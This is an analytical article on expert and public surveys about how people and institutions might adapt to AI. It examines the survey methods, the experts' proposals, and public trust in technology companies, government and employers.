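Suppose a bank gives its loan officers software that recommends a decision on each application. At first they read every file and overrule the software when they disagree. The recommendations are usually sensible, so the officers read less, and the bank gives them more files. New officers arrive who have never assessed an application themselves. Each step looks like an improvement, and no one decides to hand lending over to the software. Ten years later, a baker asks why the bank refused her a loan, and nobody there can tell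 her.

Marc Rotenberg, who directs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argued in the April report that individuals can't realistically find the errors and biases in complex systems by themselves, and that they need courts, regulators and officials who investigate complaints. The baker, for example, won't get an answer just by staying emotionally steady. Ana's team illustrates another reason for collective action, because nobody on it could gain by giving up the chatbot alone.

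The experiments on "cognitive surrender" support the step in which some officers stop checking. The later steps are less certain. A bank loses money on bad loans, so it has a reason to keep checking, though it has less reason to worry about good applicants it turned away. If the software judges better than the officers did, applicants may gain overall even while the officers lose their skill. If courts and regulators also come to rely on AI in this way, they may be no better able than the baker to correct mistakes.

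Some contributors were much more hopeful. Adam Thierer, a technology policy expert, predicted that AI would profoundly benefit humanity and prove again that people have "remarkable coping capabilities". History gives some support for this view, but it is less helpful to the baker, who may cope well with the refusal and still have no way to contest it.

### What the experts proposed

The Center's summary assigns proposals to different parts of society:

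| Who would act | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Governments | Legal limits on what AI may do, independent safety audits before release, ways to challenge automated decisions, taxes that discourage replacing workers |
| AI developers | Pauses that make users reflect, answers presented as probabilities, less design aimed at holding attention |
| Employers | AI that assists workers instead of replacing them, some areas of work without AI |
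| Educators | Teaching people how technology shapes their goals, values and identity |
| Communities | Citizen assemblies, local spaces for meeting in person, groups that manage data together |
| Individuals | Consulting other people before decisions, practicing difficult thinking, spending more time offline |

The Center didn't rank these proposals or count how many experts supported each one. Some are also easier to test than others. A way to challenge automated decisions would directly help the baker, and researchers could measure how many refusals turned out to be mistakes. There is already some experimental evidence for pauses, since the Turkish students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm to their exam results. "Existential literacy", the experts' name for what educators should teach, is harder to assess because a school may not know what a successful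 student should be able to do.

### How much 386 responses can show

The Center invited more than 4,000 experts and received 386 responses between December 26, 2025, and February 12, 2026. Of these, 251 included a written answer (249 by the count on the methodology page). The response rate was below 10%, and may have been lower still because invitees could share the link with others. Of the 269 respondents who gave a location, 62% were in North America. The Center accurately calls the exercise a non-scientific canvassing.

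The low response rate matters because people who answered may think differently from those who didn't. Suppose half of 4,000 experts are worried about AI. If 15% of the worried experts respond and 5% of the others do, the Center gets 300 worried responses and 100 unworried ones. Then 75% of respondents are worried, even though only 50% of the experts are. Nobody knows whether the real response rates differed like this, or in which direction, so the Center's percentages can't show what experts in general think. The invitation list adds to the problem because it included scholars of resilience and people who work on technology policy, who may be more likely than other experts to think resilience and policy are needed.

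The claim that the "vast majority" of respondents wanted a coordinated response must rest on the written answers, because none of the multiple-choice questions with published results covered institutions. Those questions covered the timing and extent of AI's influence, people's satisfaction with it, their resilience, and the experts' own use of AI in answering. At most 65% of respondents (251 out of 386) gave written answers. The authors used LLMs to help identify the main themes in those answers and do not report how many experts shared each theme.

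Rainie was surprised that the experts put institutions first, because he and Anderson had been thinking mainly about individuals when they wrote the questions. That makes it less likely that the Center just got the answer it was looking for. But the essay prompt asked what actions "we" must take right now to reinforce "human and systems resilience", which invites proposals for society as a whole.

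The multiple-choice answers were less alarming than the essays. About 53% expected most people to be very or somewhat resilient, and 45% expected them to be a little resilient or not resilient at all. The finding that 56% expected AI to "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activity needs careful interpretation, because those verbs describe very different amounts of power, and something can influence what people do without controlling it, as a weather forecast does for a farmer.

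In the Center's April 2025 report, the forerunner to this study, experts rated the same 12 traits that the public rated that July. More than 300 experts took part, again in a non-random sample, according to Elon University's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human*. They expected mostly negative change in nine traits, including identity and purpose, and mostly positive change in curiosity, decision-making and creativity. But when asked about AI's overall effect on the essence of being human, 50% expected roughly equal change for better and worse, 23% mostly for the worse and 16% mostly for the better.

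The two reports don't provide independent support for each other. The researchers had identified about half of the people invited in 2026 during earlier studies, so many of the same experts may have answered both times. The experts' arguments can still be good, but readers have to judge them on their merits rather than by how many experts agreed.

### Whom the public thinks could help

The May 2026 survey used a national sample, so its percentages are evidence about Americans in general. The last column of this table includes people who gave no answer.

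| Institution | Extremely or very effective | Somewhat effective | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology companies that create AI tools | 39% | 38% | 23% |
| Colleges and universities | 34% | 44% | 22% |
| Employers | 27% | 47% | 26% |
| Schools | 26% | 46% | 28% |

Rainie and Anderson report significantly lower confidence in the legal system, state and federal governments, and religious institutions. They call the public's views "split, yet generally hopeful", which is accurate only if "somewhat effective" counts as a hopeful answer. For each institution, fewer than 40% of adults chose one of the top two ratings.

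Technology companies' 5-point lead over colleges is small but probably not due to chance. The margin of error for the difference is about 4 points, assuming a design effect like that of the Center's January 2025 survey. The lead disappears when "somewhat" answers are included, with 78% for colleges and 77% for technology companies.

Respondents also had to decide for themselves what adapting successfully means. A retired teacher who takes it to mean learning to use Gemini would naturally expect help from Google, which makes it, but she may see little Google could do if she takes it to mean keeping her friendships and sense of purpose. The high rating for technology companies may partly reflect the first meaning, while the survey's main fears, including doubts about other people's critical thinking, relate to the second.

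### Able, willing and trusted

An institution can be able to help but unwilling to, and people may distrust even one that is both able and willing. For example, a tobacco company may know better than anyone how to make cigarettes less addictive, but smokers have good reason to doubt that it will.

An AI company is in a similar position when a student asks a chatbot to write her essay. The company has the engineers to make the chatbot ask for her own draft first, and she might learn more that way. But she might also switch to a competitor whose chatbot writes the essay immediately. The experts' appeal to developers to stop designing for attention and profit suggests that they, too, were more worried about whether companies would help than whether they could.

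Rainie and Anderson's wording, that technology companies "could be" effective, is closest to a question about ability. Elon University's *Elon survey finds most Americans believe human purpose is in peril* (2026) describes the same results as "confidence in institutions helping people adapt to AI", which sounds more like an expectation that they will help. Someone could think OpenAI has the means to help millions of people adapt but have no confidence that it will.

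Surveys suggest that many people think technology companies could help but distrust their leaders. In May, 77% of adults told the Center that technology companies could be at least somewhat effective. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some and 3% had a lot. If opinions changed little between the two surveys, at least 51% of adults (77 + 74 − 100) must hold both views, including at least a third of the 39% who gave the companies one of the top two ratings (39 + 74 − 100 = 13 points out of 39).

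These are separate surveys, so the minimums could be off by several points. Also, one survey's questions were about companies, while the other's were about their leaders. An employee might trust the engineers at Anthropic or Microsoft more than the chief executive, or trust a product she uses every day without having an opinion about its maker.

Trust in individual executives is also low. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) reports a poll in which the share of respondents who distrusted each executive ranged from 65% for Microsoft's Satya Nadella to 81% for Alex Karp of the data company Palantir. About 75% distrusted Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Alphabet's Sundar Pichai. Some of this may be unfamiliarity, since people who have never heard of Karp could reasonably say they don't trust him.

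A YouGov daily question on November 13, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), asked about the heads of major AI companies as a group. Because it asked about trustworthiness "in general", people might have answered it by thinking about privacy, honesty, politics or wealth, none of which bears directly on whether a company could teach someone to use AI well. A low score on this question is therefore compatible with the Center's 39%.

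People like these companies mostly for their usefulness. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) tested a list of positive statements about U.S. AI companies and found that people associated them most strongly with access to information and scientific research. Statements that the companies sincerely want to limit harm and that their leaders are credible ranked lower. If people see a company as useful but not especially sincere, they would rate it well on ability and badly on trust, as they have rated AI companies.

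### Workers' confidence in government

The Imagining the Digital Future Center's October 2026 survey on work came closer to measuring what people expect to happen. It found that 11% of workers were highly confident that government agencies will be helpful if AI significantly affects their jobs, while 58% had little or no confidence. Being confident requires believing that agencies will be both able and willing to help, which is a stricter standard than the one applied to technology companies in May. Comparing the 11% with the companies' 39% therefore doesn't show how far ahead the companies are.

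Respondents also rated every local institution the Center tested as more unprepared than prepared for changes in the job market. Some of the doubt about government may have little to do with AI. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, notes that people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most trusting of their own governments to regulate AI, while those in North America and Europe are more skeptical.

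This is a problem for the experts' plan because many of their most ambitious proposals depend on governments. Rainie acknowledged this to Elon News Network, saying "we're going to have to rebuild the institutions that we've lost trust in". He said trust in public education, government and religious organizations had declined over recent generations. If rebuilding that trust takes decades, it may come too late to help the people whose jobs change first.

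### Rules, training and self-reliance

People with little confidence in agencies may still want the government involved in AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 91% called national guardrails for AI important. People may want the government to regulate AI without expecting it to help them find new work if they lose their jobs. High ratings for companies' ability and low trust in their leaders also fit a policy in which companies build the protections and someone else checks them.

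People may support independent standards for AI without agreeing on who should write them. In a poll that Euronews reported, only 36% thought an independent expert body should set the rules.

For workers, the most practical help may come from employers. In the October survey, 52% of jobholders said that training and guidance on AI's limits, and on when human judgment should come first, would be extremely or very helpful. Employers could start offering this soon, but only 27% of adults in the May survey thought employers could be highly effective at helping people adapt. People may doubt that employers will provide such training, or they may think it would solve only a small part of the problem.

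The October survey also found that 60% of adults agree that workers must adapt on their own rather than expect outside help. Agreeing with this doesn't necessarily mean rejecting the experts' view. Some people may agree because they think workers ought to look after themselves, while others may have concluded that no help is coming and could strongly support a government program if they believed it would work. The survey also found that 59% think wealth generated by AI should be widely shared, so at least 19% of adults (60 + 59 − 100) hold both views.

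The ratings can't show which institution would help people most, since few respondents are likely to have seen any of them help people adapt to AI on a large scale. Researchers could learn more by randomly offering workers a course from an AI company, a local college or their own employer. A year later, they could compare how well each group catches a chatbot's mistakes, how many workers in it still have jobs, and whether those workers feel they have any say in how their workplace uses AI.
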